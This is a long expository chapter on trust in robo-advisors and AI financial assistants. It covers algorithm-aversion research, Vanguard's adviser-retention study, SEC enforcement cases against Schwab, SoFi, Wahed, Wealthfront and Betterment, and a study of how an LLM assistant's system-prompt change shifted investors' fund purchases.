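Failing to tell clients about the trading halt is harder to defend than the halt itself. A client who knew that trading would resume at noon, and why, could have used the time to think, complain, or arrange to get cash elsewhere. In the last week of February 2020, the worst for shares in more than a decade, Betterment and Wealthfront stayed online while some popular brokerages' platforms went offline, according to InvestmentNews' *How robo-advisers performed during coronavirus sell-off* (2020).

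## Why people trust or distrust automated advice

Most robo-advisor clients stayed invested when markets fell, but people can stay with a service without trusting it. Some keep a service whose recommendations they often ignore, while people who would choose a human adviser may still follow a machine's advice once they see it. At Vanguard, clients' human advisers affected who stayed, but it is less clear whether the best advisers helped clients judge the service or just kept them in it.

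### Four measures of trust

Researchers measure trust in a service by asking people about it directly, or by tracking how many sign up, how often users follow its recommendations, or how long they stay. These measures can give different results for the same service. In the French savings plans, few employees subscribed, which suggests distrust, and subscribers ignored more than half of their alerts. Yet none had cancelled by November 2018, which on its own would suggest complete trust.

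Each measure also reflects things other than trust. A saver may not sign up because she has never heard of the service, ignore an alert because she is busy, or stay because leaving takes effort. People may also misjudge how much they rely on a machine. In the University of Washington dissertation *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, Croom argues that going back and forth with a generative AI tool leads investors to underestimate its help and mistake its abilities for their own.

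### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between forecasts from a statistical model and from a person. Participants who had seen the model perform were especially likely to reject it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar mistakes.

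*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) also describes "softer" forms of aversion, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which performs better. That preference may be a reasonable guess, but rejecting an algorithm after watching it do better is harder to defend.

In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Participants made an estimate, saw some advice and could then revise their answer. The researchers measured the influence of the advice as

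**(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

If someone guesses that a person in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, sees advice of 170 and changes her answer to 160, she has moved halfway toward the advice, so it has a weight of 0.5. Participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people.

Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. People's preference for the algorithm also weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own, rather than between its estimate and another person's.

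Trust also depends on the subject of the advice. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), a review of earlier research, cites evidence that people trust algorithms more with objective tasks, such as buying stocks, than with subjective ones, such as recommending jokes. It also cites a 2020 study by Dietvorst and Bharti, in which people were more likely to reject an algorithm if they thought it could not give a nearly perfect answer. Investment results are easy to measure but hard to predict, so the first finding suggests that people would be more likely to trust automated financial advice, while the second suggests they would be more likely to reject it.

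### Advice from ChatGPT and from professionals

Experiments on investing have found little aversion to algorithms. In a 2023 study by Germann and Merkle, which Antoniou summarises, participants had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm as their financial intermediary and cared mainly about investment returns.

In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) ran three experiments with money at stake, in which 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when they could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. Merkle concludes that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations.

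The preference for ChatGPT's advice weakened when participants saw how their investments were doing along the way. Merkle thinks the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. This fits the earlier finding that people care mainly about returns.

People can follow bad advice, so following advice more often is not always an improvement. The recommendations came from two sources, so participants may have responded to differences in content or wording as well as to the adviser's identity.

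People's behaviour outside the laboratory also differs from their stated opinions. According to MIT Sloan (2026), more than half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom have asked generative AI for financial advice, which is probably more than consult a human adviser. Yet *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes research in which participants consistently rated human advisers more competent than AI.

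People can reasonably use an adviser they consider second best. A chat assistant is cheap and needs no appointment, and many of its users may have no human adviser. The usage figure also counts people who asked once and ignored the answer, so it measures adoption rather than how often people follow the advice.

### Belief or dislike

A person might avoid an algorithm because she thinks it is less able than a human, or because she dislikes using it however able it is. Better evidence could change her belief but would not remove the dislike. Antoniou's model separates the two causes:

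**aversion = w(H − A) + (d − h)**

H and A are the average abilities people attribute to humans and algorithms, and d and h are how much they dislike relying on algorithms and humans, respectively. The weight w is how much people rely on those general beliefs about ability when judging a particular answer, and it shrinks when they can judge the answer directly. Aversion that comes from beliefs should therefore be smaller for questions with clear answers, while aversion that comes from dislike should be the same for every question.

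In March 2025, Antoniou asked 349 people in the United Kingdom to judge whether five answers to economics questions were correct. Some saw questions with clear mathematical answers, and others saw questions that called for more judgment. Antoniou told some participants that economists had written the answers, told others that AI chatbots had, and gave the rest no source. Participants earned 50 pence for each correct judgment.

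Participants rated the human and AI answers about the same on both kinds of question, so there was no aversion for Antoniou to explain. Beliefs and dislikes could have cancelled each other out, but Antoniou found no sign of this.

The experiment could have missed a moderate difference. For the objective questions, Antoniou subtracted the number of answers judged incorrect from the number judged correct, and treated the two sources as equivalent if their scores differed by less than 1.5 points. Changing one judgment moves the score by 2 points, so the sources could count as equivalent even if the shares of answers people accepted differed by nearly 15 percentage points. Judging someone else's economics answer also requires less trust than handing over savings.

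On average, participants judged the AI answers no more harshly than the human ones, although only about 36% said they trusted algorithms more than 50%. A survey alone would have suggested widespread distrust.

### Giving up performance to attract users

If people reject a good algorithm, a provider might do better with a weaker one that they will accept. *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023) tested this with 409 participants, mostly students at the University of Pisa, in the summer of 2020. Participants could trade three artificial stocks three times a day. They spent one week trading alone and another with a rule-based algorithm, then chose whether to use it in the third week.

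Stocks that had just risen were likely to rise again, so the best strategy was usually to buy or keep those and sell the ones that had fallen. An active algorithm followed this strategy, while a passive one stopped participants from trading. Each algorithm made the decisions in every second round, and only some participants could override it.

| Algorithm | Trading score with the algorithm | Share who adopted it |
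|---|---|---|
| Passive, no overrides | 0.13 | 27% |
| Passive, overrides allowed | 0.17 | 37% |
| Active, no overrides | 0.55 | 40% |
| Active, overrides allowed | 0.32 | 43% |

A score of 1 means always following the best strategy, and −1 means always doing the opposite. People trading alone in the first week averaged 0.02. The scores in the table come from participants who used an algorithm in that week.

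The passive algorithm was a poor compromise because it performed worse than the active one and attracted fewer people. Allowing overrides attracted more users, as it had in earlier forecasting experiments, but participants rejected 22% of the active algorithm's decisions. If everyone who adopts the active algorithm gets the average score in the table and everyone else scores 0.02, the whole group averages 0.23 without overrides and 0.15 with them, so the extra users do not make up for the worse trading.

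The algorithm's design affected adoption mainly among participants who had used it the week before deciding whether to adopt it. In that group, adoption ranged from 19% for the passive version without overrides to 50% for the active version with overrides. Participants who had used the algorithm two weeks earlier adopted all four versions at similar rates, so a preference based on a short trial may not last.

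Participants also judged the algorithm partly by luck. Even the best strategy was right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for never trading, so one week of results was weak evidence of which was better. Among the quarter of participants with the worst results on their own, 46% adopted the algorithm, compared with 31% of the quarter with the best. Adoption was 25% among those for whom the algorithm had been right least often and 41% among those for whom it had been right most often.

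Participants with a strong disposition effect needed the most help but were somewhat less likely to adopt the algorithm. About 32% of the quarter with the strongest effect adopted it, compared with 41% of the quarter with the weakest.

### A model of why clients leave

The Pisa experiment shows who accepts an algorithm after a short trial, but not who keeps using one for years. *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023) studies continued use of the hybrid service at Vanguard, where Greig works. Its model includes three possible reasons for leaving an automated service: lasting discomfort with it, pessimism about its ability, and uncertainty about how well it will perform.

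A client joins without knowing how good the service is. She has an initial expectation of how much more it will earn than her alternative, and she is more or less sure of that expectation. She then sees a return, updates her expectation and decides whether to stay. In the simplest version of the model, she makes this decision once and leaves if

**D − (1 − k)m − ky + e ≥ 0**

D is her discomfort, expressed as the extra return she needs to make staying worthwhile. m is the extra return she expected at the start, and y is the extra return she has seen. e covers everything else that might make her leave, such as needing the money.

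k is the weight she puts on what she has seen, between 0 and 1. If her initial expectation is as firm as if she had already watched the service for n periods, k is 1/(n + 1). Someone whose confidence is worth four periods of results has a k of 0.2, and someone whose confidence is worth one period has a k of 0.5.

If the service does 4 percentage points worse than the alternative and e is zero, changing any one of the three components is enough to make the client leave.

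| Client | D | m | k | Left side of the equation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 | Stays |
| More discomfort | 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Leaves |
| More pessimism | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Leaves |
| More uncertainty | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Leaves |

If the service instead does 4 points better, all four clients stay, and the uncertain one is the furthest from leaving. Uncertainty therefore makes clients react more strongly to results, good or bad. Discomfort and pessimism make them more likely to leave whatever the results.

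### What random matching showed

Vanguard's scheduling system matched new clients with advisers who had free time and room for more clients, regardless of how well those advisers retained clients. For each client, Greig and colleagues ranked advisers by the share of their other clients who stayed, so that the client's own decision could not affect the ranking. They compared clients of advisers above and below the median. The two groups had similar portfolios and returns before joining, and their average ages were 64.5 and 65.7. The adviser had no measurable effect on the investments.

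*Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that 90.6% of clients with a high-retention adviser were still enrolled after three years, compared with 86.8% of those with a low-retention adviser. At any given time, clients in the first group were about 25% less likely to leave. The data cover 2014 to 2018.

The monthly quit rates in the 2023 version show how the researchers connected these differences to the model.

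| Adviser | After a month when the market did not fall | After a month when it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Low-retention | 0.37% | 0.51% |
| High-retention | 0.28% | 0.30% |

After months without a market fall, clients of high-retention advisers were 23% less likely to quit, which could mean they felt less discomfort or less pessimism. A market fall raised their quit rate by 90% less than it raised the other group's, which in the model means they were less uncertain about the service.

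The 90% figure depends on how bad performance is measured. The 2025 version also used a second measure, whether a client's average return since joining was negative. By that measure, clients of high-retention advisers reacted only about 45% less, and the statistical evidence for a difference was weak.

### Discomfort is hard to separate from pessimism

In the 2023 version, the researchers looked at clients who had been in the service longer to separate discomfort from pessimism. In the model, a client's initial expectation matters less as she sees more results, so pessimism should eventually fade while discomfort remains. Among these clients, a high-retention adviser still reduced the normal quit rate by 21%, almost as much as among all clients. The researchers concluded that discomfort mattered more than pessimism.

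This argument assumes that experienced clients had mostly finished learning about the service. The 2023 version supports that assumption, because experienced clients barely reacted to market falls. But in the 2025 version, which used clients' own returns, experienced clients of low-retention advisers reacted to a bad month almost as much as newer clients did. The people who stay longest may also have been more comfortable with the service from the start.

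The 2025 version no longer estimates pessimism. It assumes that all clients correctly expected the service's average advantage over self-managed portfolios, so any actual pessimism would show up elsewhere in the model. It estimates that clients of a low-retention adviser started out as confident as if they had already seen 12 years of results, and clients of a high-retention adviser as if they had seen 20. One bad month should therefore barely change what either group expects.

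Greig and colleagues also estimate the lasting benefit of being in the service, apart from investment returns. The difference between the two kinds of adviser was worth as much to clients as an extra return of 0.3% a year, about the same as the service's fee. In the model, this benefit accounts for about 90% of what clients gain from a high-retention adviser, and greater confidence adds little.

The estimated benefit was positive even with a low-retention adviser, so the average client did not behave as if she found the service unpleasant. This is partly because people who strongly dislike automation probably never joined. Clients also received help with taxes and financial planning, which could outweigh any discomfort with the software.

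But the size of the benefit is hard to believe. Converted in the same way, it is worth almost 5% a year with a low-retention adviser, or about $23,000 on the median account of $479,000. The estimate is this large because very few clients leave, and the model assumes they reconsider their decision every month. It is more likely that many stayed because they rarely thought about leaving, which the model treats as satisfaction.

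### How much money clients delegate

The research at Vanguard does not show whether a good adviser leads people to delegate more of their wealth. Greig and colleagues could not see what clients held at other firms, so clients in the 2025 model either delegate everything or leave. But a version of the model that Rossi (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors*, presented does give a formula for the share a client should delegate:

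**share = (m + σ²/2) / σ²**

Here m is the extra log return the client currently expects each year, and σ is the volatility of the robo-advisor's portfolio. If the result is negative, she delegates nothing. At 15% volatility, she would delegate 94% of her wealth if she expected an extra return of 1%, and 72% if she expected 0.5%.

In the model, discomfort is the same however much a client delegates, like a flat subscription fee, so it does not appear in the formula. It can make her leave, but if she stays, it does not change how much she delegates. Data on people's total wealth could test this prediction. If discomfort instead grows with the amount of money at stake, uncomfortable clients would stay but delegate less.

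### Whether a human face improves judgment

High-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with their clients, compared with 115 for low-retention advisers. The difference came from meetings the advisers scheduled, not ones clients requested. Low-retention advisers spent more time with clients than high-retention advisers did only when markets were bad, and by then it was too late to keep some of those clients.

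More contact may have helped clients understand the service. Clients of low-retention advisers spent about 16% more time on Vanguard's website, perhaps looking for explanations they had not received. Those who left were more likely to say they disagreed with the investment approach or wanted to manage their own money. Clients who left high-retention advisers more often mentioned costs and performance, which are reasons an informed customer might give.

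But the advisers may also just have been persuasive. Greig and colleagues say that their model cannot distinguish a client who received better information from one whose confidence came from "coaching, handholding, or persuasion". Both clients would be less likely to leave after a bad month. Either influence helps a client if the service is good for her, but persuasion alone would also keep her in a bad service.

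Following good advice does not necessarily teach people to make better decisions. In a 2022 experiment on automated advice about repaying debt, Reuter, Rossi, Shaw and colleagues found that using the tool barely improved the choices people later made without it, even when the researchers added explicit tips. People who made every choice themselves learned the most. Participants who refused or overrode the tool reported less trust in algorithms, but the researchers asked about trust at the end of the experiment, so the distrust may have come from taking part.

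Involving a human adviser can make the advice worse if clients hold back information. Research described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy found that people may avoid telling a knowledgeable person about an embarrassing mistake because they fear being judged. For example, a client who hides a large credit card debt from her adviser could invest money that she should use to repay it.

Researchers could test whether human contact improves judgment by giving people a mix of good and bad recommendations and randomly assigning a human adviser to half of the people. Suppose people without an adviser follow 60% of the good recommendations and 30% of the bad ones. If those with an adviser follow 80% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones, the adviser has made them more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad. If they follow 80% of the good ones and still only 30% of the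 bad ones, their judgment has improved.

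## How the provider's interests enter the recommendation

A robo-advisor's provider decides which funds the software can buy, how much cash portfolios hold and what clients pay, and can profit from each decision. In several cases, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that a provider had done so without properly telling its clients. Human advisers have conflicts of interest too, but many put their own savings into the same expensive funds they recommend, so a costly portfolio does not by itself show that anyone chose it for profit.

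### What human advisers recommend

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors with different portfolios to financial advisers. Some portfolios reflected habits that could earn the adviser money, such as chasing recent winners, while others, such as a well-diversified set of very low-fee index funds, offered the adviser little. The advisers encouraged auditors to chase returns, and they pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even when the auditor's portfolio was already cheap and well diversified.

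An adviser who recommends active funds may be acting out of self-interest or may sincerely believe in them. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, looked at how Canadian advisers invested their own money. The advisers traded often, chased returns, diversified too little and preferred expensive, actively managed funds, as they advised their clients to do. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to convince.

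The advisers' beliefs cost them and their clients money. Both groups had net returns of about −3% a year, apparently relative to the market. CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*, which summarizes a 2017 draft covering 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients, puts the advisers' shortfall before fees at only 0.68%, so fees caused most of the underperformance.

The two studies are compatible because a firm that earns more from active funds can hire people who believe in them. Its clients pay the same fees whether or not those people are sincere. The people who choose a robo-advisor's settings also have beliefs about investing, and a client's account records cannot show whether they acted on a mistaken belief or out of greed.

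### Schwab's cash allocation

There is evidence of the motive in the case of Charles Schwab, a large US brokerage. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) summarises its order against three Schwab subsidiaries over the robo-advisor Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. Its own data showed that, under most market conditions, the cash would make clients less money for the same amount of risk. Schwab also advertised the service as having no advisory or hidden fees, without mentioning this cost.

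Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. For an account of size A with a fraction c in cash, the yearly amounts are

**client's cost = A × c × (r − i)**

**bank's gain = A × c × (l − i)**

Here r is the return on what the client would otherwise hold, i is the interest the client gets on the cash, and l is the interest the bank earns by lending it. Suppose a $100,000 account has 10% in cash that pays 1%, while the alternative would return 4%. The client forgoes 3% of $10,000, or $300 a year. If the bank lends the cash at 3.5%, it gains $250 a year before its own costs. These rates are illustrative, but a larger c earns the bank more at any rates where it makes a profit.

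The $300 is 0.30% of the account, more than the median robo-advisor fee of 0.25%, but it never appears as a charge on the client's statement. If the portfolio would otherwise earn 6% a year, losing 0.3 percentage points a year leaves the client with about $17,700 less after 20 years.

Holding cash can still be sensible because it reduces volatility. Comparing cash with shares would therefore exaggerate the returns investors give up by holding it. A fairer comparison is with an equally risky portfolio, such as one that holds fewer shares and replaces the cash with bonds. The SEC's finding is serious because it concerns returns at the same level of risk.

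Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's director of enforcement, said the amount of cash was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". If so, Schwab manipulated its clients, because it hid its reason for the cash. The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, of which about $52 million was surrendered profits and interest and $135 million was a penalty. They also agreed to have an independent consultant review their disclosures and marketing.

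They settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022) describes the matter as historic and says the order acknowledged that the company had addressed the problems years earlier.

A similar trade-off is easier to see at Ally Invest, where clients can pay a fee to hold less cash. On a $100,000 portfolio, the fee is $300 a year, and paying it moves $28,000 out of cash. The "free" portfolio therefore costs clients more if that $28,000 earns at least 1.1 percentage points less a year in cash than it would if invested.

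### The provider's own funds

Providers also earn money from their own exchange-traded funds and in-house fund platforms, especially if they belong to large financial institutions, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). Some, like the Indian brokerage with the free optimizer, charge for trades, which gives them a reason to encourage more trading.

A provider can favour its own funds by excluding other firms' funds from the selection. JPMorgan launched a robo-advisor that held only the bank's own exchange-traded funds, according to Institutional Investor's *Caveat Investor*. Clients paid 0.35% a year, and the bank waived the funds' own fees. Betterment charged 0.25% for portfolios of other firms' funds, plus those funds' fees, so JPMorgan was cheaper only if those fees came to more than 0.10%. Clients could work out which service was cheaper, but they could not see which funds JPMorgan's software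 would have picked from a wider selection.

Providers can also use clients' money to help launch funds. On 12 April 2019, the robo-advisor SoFi Wealth sold other firms' funds in about 20,000 client accounts and bought two new funds sponsored by its parent company. The SEC (2021) found that SoFi Wealth had not told clients that it preferred its parent's funds, or that it was using their money to promote the brand and make the new funds more attractive to the market. The sales had tax consequences for many clients, which SoFi Wealth had not considered. The firm paid a $300,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The legal website JD Supra points out that a provider can have a conflict of interest even when the benefit is not a stream of cash.

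Wahed Invest, a robo-advisor that follows Islamic law, did something similar three months later. It sold its clients' individual stocks and put more than $13 million of their money into its own new fund, which would earn Wahed extra fees from some of the accounts. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wahed Invest LLC* (2022), Wahed disclosed the conflict of interest only after the transfer, so clients had no chance to refuse.

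Robo-advisors often favour funds from their own institution, according to *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025), though it is hard to tell how common this is. The clearest figures come from a related business, model portfolios, which are ready-made mixes of funds that asset managers usually design for human advisers to use with clients. Brogaard, Gerasimova and Liu found that the designers tended to favour their own funds, according to InvestmentNews' *Boom in model portfolios slammed in new paper*. A fund was more than three times as likely to enter a model if it had the same parent company as the designer, according to FA Magazine's *Wall Street's Model Portfolio Boom Gets Slammed in New Paper*. Those funds charged 0.06 percentage points more on average, or $60 a year on $100,000, and had returned 0.67 points less in the year to date.

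The higher fee is better evidence of harm, because a few months of returns are a poor guide to how a fund will do later. Designers may also add their own funds because they know those funds better. Robo-advisors have much the same incentive, but the threefold difference may not apply to them.

A link to a fund company does not always make a robo-advisor worse. Vanguard and Fidelity both sell their own funds, yet Morningstar's 2025 review ranked their robo-advisors among the best, partly for their low costs. Several bank-affiliated services did less well because of higher costs, poor transparency or limited tools.

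### Wealthfront's risk parity fund

In early 2018, Wealthfront moved many of its larger clients into a risk-parity fund run by its own subsidiary. Risk parity tries to balance the risk from shares, bonds and other assets instead of the amount of money in each. Wealthfront automatically put up to 20% of the money in accounts worth more than $100,000 into the fund, and clients who did not want this had to log in and decline, according to InvestmentNews' *Wealthfront has courted controversy with risk-parity fund* (2019).

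The fund charged 0.50% a year. A client with $150,000 and the full 20% in the fund would pay the subsidiary $150 a year, on top of Wealthfront's usual advisory fee of $375. In its announcement, Wealthfront said the fund would raise clients' average fund costs by a net 0.08 percentage points, or $120 in this example. The net increase is less than $150 because the new fund replaced others that also charged fees.

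Schwab's clients did not know what the cash was costing them, whereas Wealthfront announced its fund's fee and gave clients two weeks to opt out. The objection to Wealthfront is that it chose a default that increased its own revenue at the expense of clients who did nothing.

Clients who noticed the fee complained on social media, and in April Wealthfront (2018) halved it to 0.25%. The fund already held close to $500 million, so the cut saved clients about $1.25 million a year. The company said it could afford the lower fee because the fund was nearing scale. But Financial Planning's *Wealthfront cuts fees on risk parity fund after user backlash* reports that chief executive Andy Rachleff admitted the reaction had surprised the firm. The disclosure and the opt-out had at least given clients a way to object.

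The stated fee also left out the financing costs of the fund's swaps, which are contracts that pay the fund the return on an asset it doesn't own. InvestmentNews reported that for part of 2018, clients were probably paying closer to 1% in total on a large part of the fund's holdings.

The fund lost more than 9% between late January and mid-May 2018, and a year later it was still down about 5% from its launch. These losses are weak evidence against the original decision, since a sound strategy can have a bad year. The fund also rose about 11% in the first months of 2019, compared with roughly 9% for an index of similar strategies.

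### False claims about tax-loss harvesting

Some providers misdescribed their software without an obvious plan to profit from the fault. Two such cases involved tax-loss harvesting, which means selling an investment that has lost value to reduce the client's tax bill and buying a similar one in its place. If the client buys the same or a nearly identical investment within 30 days of the sale, this is a wash sale under US tax rules, and she cannot use the loss that year.

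From October 2012 to mid-May 2016, Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid trades that might trigger wash sales. Its software was not programmed to do this, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018). At least 31% of the accounts using the service had some wash sales.

The cost to clients was small. From 2014 to 2016, wash sales came to about 2.3% of the losses Wealthfront harvested. For a client with $10,000 of harvested losses, that is $230, or about $58 in tax at a 25% rate, and she might still be able to use the loss in a later year. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty in one of the SEC's first enforcement actions against robo-advisors.

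The same order describes a clearer conflict of interest. Wealthfront paid bloggers about $97,000 for referring clients, with payments based on how much those clients deposited, and did not make the required disclosures. It also republished praise on Twitter from its own employees and investors without mentioning their financial interest. A reader could therefore have read biased advice about which robo-advisor to use before any software assessed them.

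Betterment's problems lasted about as long and cost clients more. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) lists the losses from each.

| Problem | Accounts that lost out | Lost tax benefits | Rough average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned accounts every other day while advertising daily scans | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
| Did not disclose limits for clients who combined its portfolios with another manager's | At least 3,200 | $1.0 million | $310 |
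| Coding errors that switched the service off | At least 700 | $1.1 million | $1,570 |

Betterment reduced the scans in January 2016 because of constraints on trading volume, and it did not analyse how the change would affect clients. The limits on combined portfolios were a reasonable precaution against negative tax consequences, including wash sales, but Betterment was at fault for not disclosing them. Betterment settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $9 million penalty, which goes to affected clients, according to the SEC (2023).

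Unlike Schwab, which earned money from clients' cash, Wealthfront and Betterment do not appear to have profited directly from the missed tax savings. They still had an interest in the claims, because a service that sounds more thorough attracts more clients. Accurate descriptions would have fixed most of the deception at these two firms. Schwab's clients would have held the same cash even with an accurate description, unless they moved their money.

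### Whether code is easier to audit than a conversation

In principle, software is much easier to check than a human adviser. Mullainathan and colleagues had to send people to meet advisers, but a regulator could run thousands of invented clients through a robo-advisor's questionnaire and record every portfolio. It could change one answer at a time, or add a cheaper outside fund to the menu, and see whether the recommendation changed. Regulators can also use account records to measure the harm, as the SEC did at Betterment, which they could rarely do for a misleading remark in an adviser's office.

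Outsiders seldom get that kind of access. Lambrecht and colleagues say the workings of robo-advisors are usually proprietary and fairly opaque. They quote Vanguard telling customers in 2023 that its technology manages their investments "all behind the scenes".

Betterment missed serious faults in its software despite having full access to the code. One error disabled tax-loss harvesting in at least 150 accounts for nearly three years, and the firm found it only after an outside adviser asked about the level of harvesting in clients' accounts. It found another, which affected more than 600 accounts, after a client inquired. When SEC staff asked which clients had turned the service on, Betterment could not produce accurate records for March 2016 to October 2017. Compliance staff reviewed what the firm told clients and engineers changed the software, but until 2021 the firm lacked adequate procedures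 to make sure the two groups communicated.

Code also shows what a provider chose, but not why. An auditor could have found a clear percentage for cash in Schwab's software without learning that the firm's own analyses counted against that percentage. *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?*, a law review note, argues that regulators should focus on the duty of loyalty, because firms can program their existing conflicts of interest into an algorithm. Checking for loyalty requires internal analyses and revenue plans as well as code.

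The case for automation is weaker still because a single biased setting can reach so many people. The Canadian advisers had an average of about 149 clients each. SoFi Wealth changed about 20,000 accounts in one day, roughly the number of clients that 134 of those advisers would serve, and a hidden sales instruction in a chat assistant could reach far more people. Human advisers who earn the same commissions may all be biased in the same direction, so the real difference is smaller than this comparison implies. A central setting is also quicker to correct. On a single day in April 2019, Betterment restored daily scans for every client using the service.

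A setting that costs each client little can go unnoticed for years and still earn the provider a lot. If a provider gained $250 a year from the cash in each of 20,000 accounts, it would make $5 million a year, while normal market movements would hide each client's loss. Comparing accounts with a friend who uses the same service would not reveal the loss either, because the friend's portfolio would have the same bias.

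## How chat assistants change what investors buy

Investors on a US wealth platform put more of their new money into index funds after they started using a chat assistant built on a large language model. In December 2025, the platform rewrote the assistant's standing instructions to make it name specific investments more often, and users bought more funds. When the platform reversed the change in January, their purchases fell back. The advice was mostly sound by finance-textbook standards, but assistants give much riskier advice to people who ask them for stocks.

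### Conversations matched with trades

In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) could see both what people asked an AI system and what they traded, whereas researchers can usually see only one. She studied Mezzi, a platform that launched an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Mezzi's users link their brokerage and retirement accounts from different institutions, so she could match about 70,000 pairs of prompts and answers with what each person went on to buy and hold. Baldinger was an unpaid contractor for Mezzi and reports no financial interest in the company.

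*Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) contains many of the detailed results. Arpit Gupta, a finance professor at New York University, supervised Baldinger's doctoral research, so his enthusiastic summary is not an independent review.

Users asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of prompts, while the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. When users did not mention a particular stock, about 90% of its buy recommendations were for an exchange-traded fund or mutual fund. According to Gupta, this preference for funds held across topics and underlying models. It counts against the fear that assistants would be purely sycophantic, agreeing with whatever the investor already wanted to do.

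Within ten trading days, users acted on 36% of the answers that contained a buy recommendation. This figure may overstate how often the assistant changed their decisions, because someone who already bought the same fund every month could appear to be following its advice.

People started using the assistant in different months, so Baldinger estimated what it did change with a staggered difference-in-differences design, comparing people who had started with those who had not yet done so. After adoption, the share of newly invested money that went into index funds rose by 7.6 percentage points, from roughly 33% to 41%.

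Robo-advisors that took over whole portfolios produced much larger shifts, but they did not have to persuade the client again before each purchase. The Mezzi effect lasted for at least nine months, so excitement about a new tool is a less likely explanation. The investments that users bought also became less risky, with company-specific volatility falling by 11% to 14%, and fund fees fell too.

### The return that investors stopped giving up

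Baldinger measures the benefit as a fall in return loss, which is the expected return an investor forgoes by being underdiversified, given the risk she is taking. As a formula, this is

**return loss = S × σ − μ**

Here σ is the volatility of the investor's portfolio and μ is its expected return above the riskless rate. S is the Sharpe ratio of a well-diversified portfolio, so S × σ is that portfolio's expected return above the riskless rate when scaled to the same volatility as the investor's.

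Suppose an investor holds the five stocks from the earlier diversification example, with a volatility of 26.5% and an expected return of 5% above cash. A fund holding a great many such stocks has the same expected return but a volatility of only 21.9%. If she held the fund instead, and borrowed to buy more of it until her portfolio's volatility was also 26.5%, she could expect about 6.1% above cash. Her return loss is therefore about 1.1 percentage points, or a little over $1,000 a year on $100,000.

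After people adopted the assistant, their annual return loss fell by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified portfolios. On $100,000, these are gains of $430 and $1,010 a year. Gupta compares the average gain to the gap between investors who are good with numbers and those who are not.

The average gain looks large for a 7.6-point shift in purchases. If the investor with five stocks moved 7.6% of her portfolio into the fund, her return loss would fall by only about 14 basis points, and new purchases change a portfolio gradually. Much of the gain therefore probably came from people with one or two stocks, or from other changes, such as choosing less volatile companies. The average gain also depends on assumed returns, as do the estimates for Vanguard's clients.

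### An instruction switched on and off

Investors chose when to start using the assistant, and some may have done so because they had just decided to sort out their finances. Baldinger has some evidence against this, since investors' purchases were not already drifting toward index funds before they adopted the assistant. But a sudden decision to invest more sensibly would also produce a jump in the month of adoption, when the effect appeared, without any earlier trend.

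The December 2025 change is better evidence because users had no part in it. Mezzi rewrote its chat assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see. The new version encouraged the assistant to recommend specific stocks and funds. Mezzi withdrew that version in January 2026.

| Period | Answers with an explicit buy recommendation | Fund share of purchases |
|---|---|---|
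| Before the change | 18% | Starting level |
| New instruction in force | 33% | About 8 points higher |
| After the reversal | 6% | About 8 points lower again |

People's private reasons for adopting the assistant cannot explain this pattern, because the same people used it throughout. Any other explanation has to account for why fund purchases rose when the instruction was added and fell when it was removed.

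The instruction called for tickers but, in Gupta's description, not for funds. The preference for funds came from the models, and the operator's instruction made it appear more often. An operator can therefore shift its users' money in a direction it never specified and may not have intended. This is steering as defined earlier, though nothing suggests that Mezzi was trying to deceive anyone.

Explicit recommendations rose by 15 percentage points and then fell by 27, but the fund share of purchases changed by about 8 points each time. If purchases had responded in proportion, the second change would have been about 14 points. Some users may have kept buying funds out of habit, or the assistant may have kept praising index funds without naming one. The estimates may also be too rough to compare this closely.

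### What one platform cannot show

Some American investors sell losing investments in December, before the tax year ends, and others invest bonuses or make new retirement contributions in January. A seasonal habit that raised fund purchases in December and lowered them in January would look much like an effect of the instruction. Comparing the assistant's users with other investors on the platform over the same weeks, or with investors in the same weeks a year earlier, would help separate seasonal effects from the instruction's effect.

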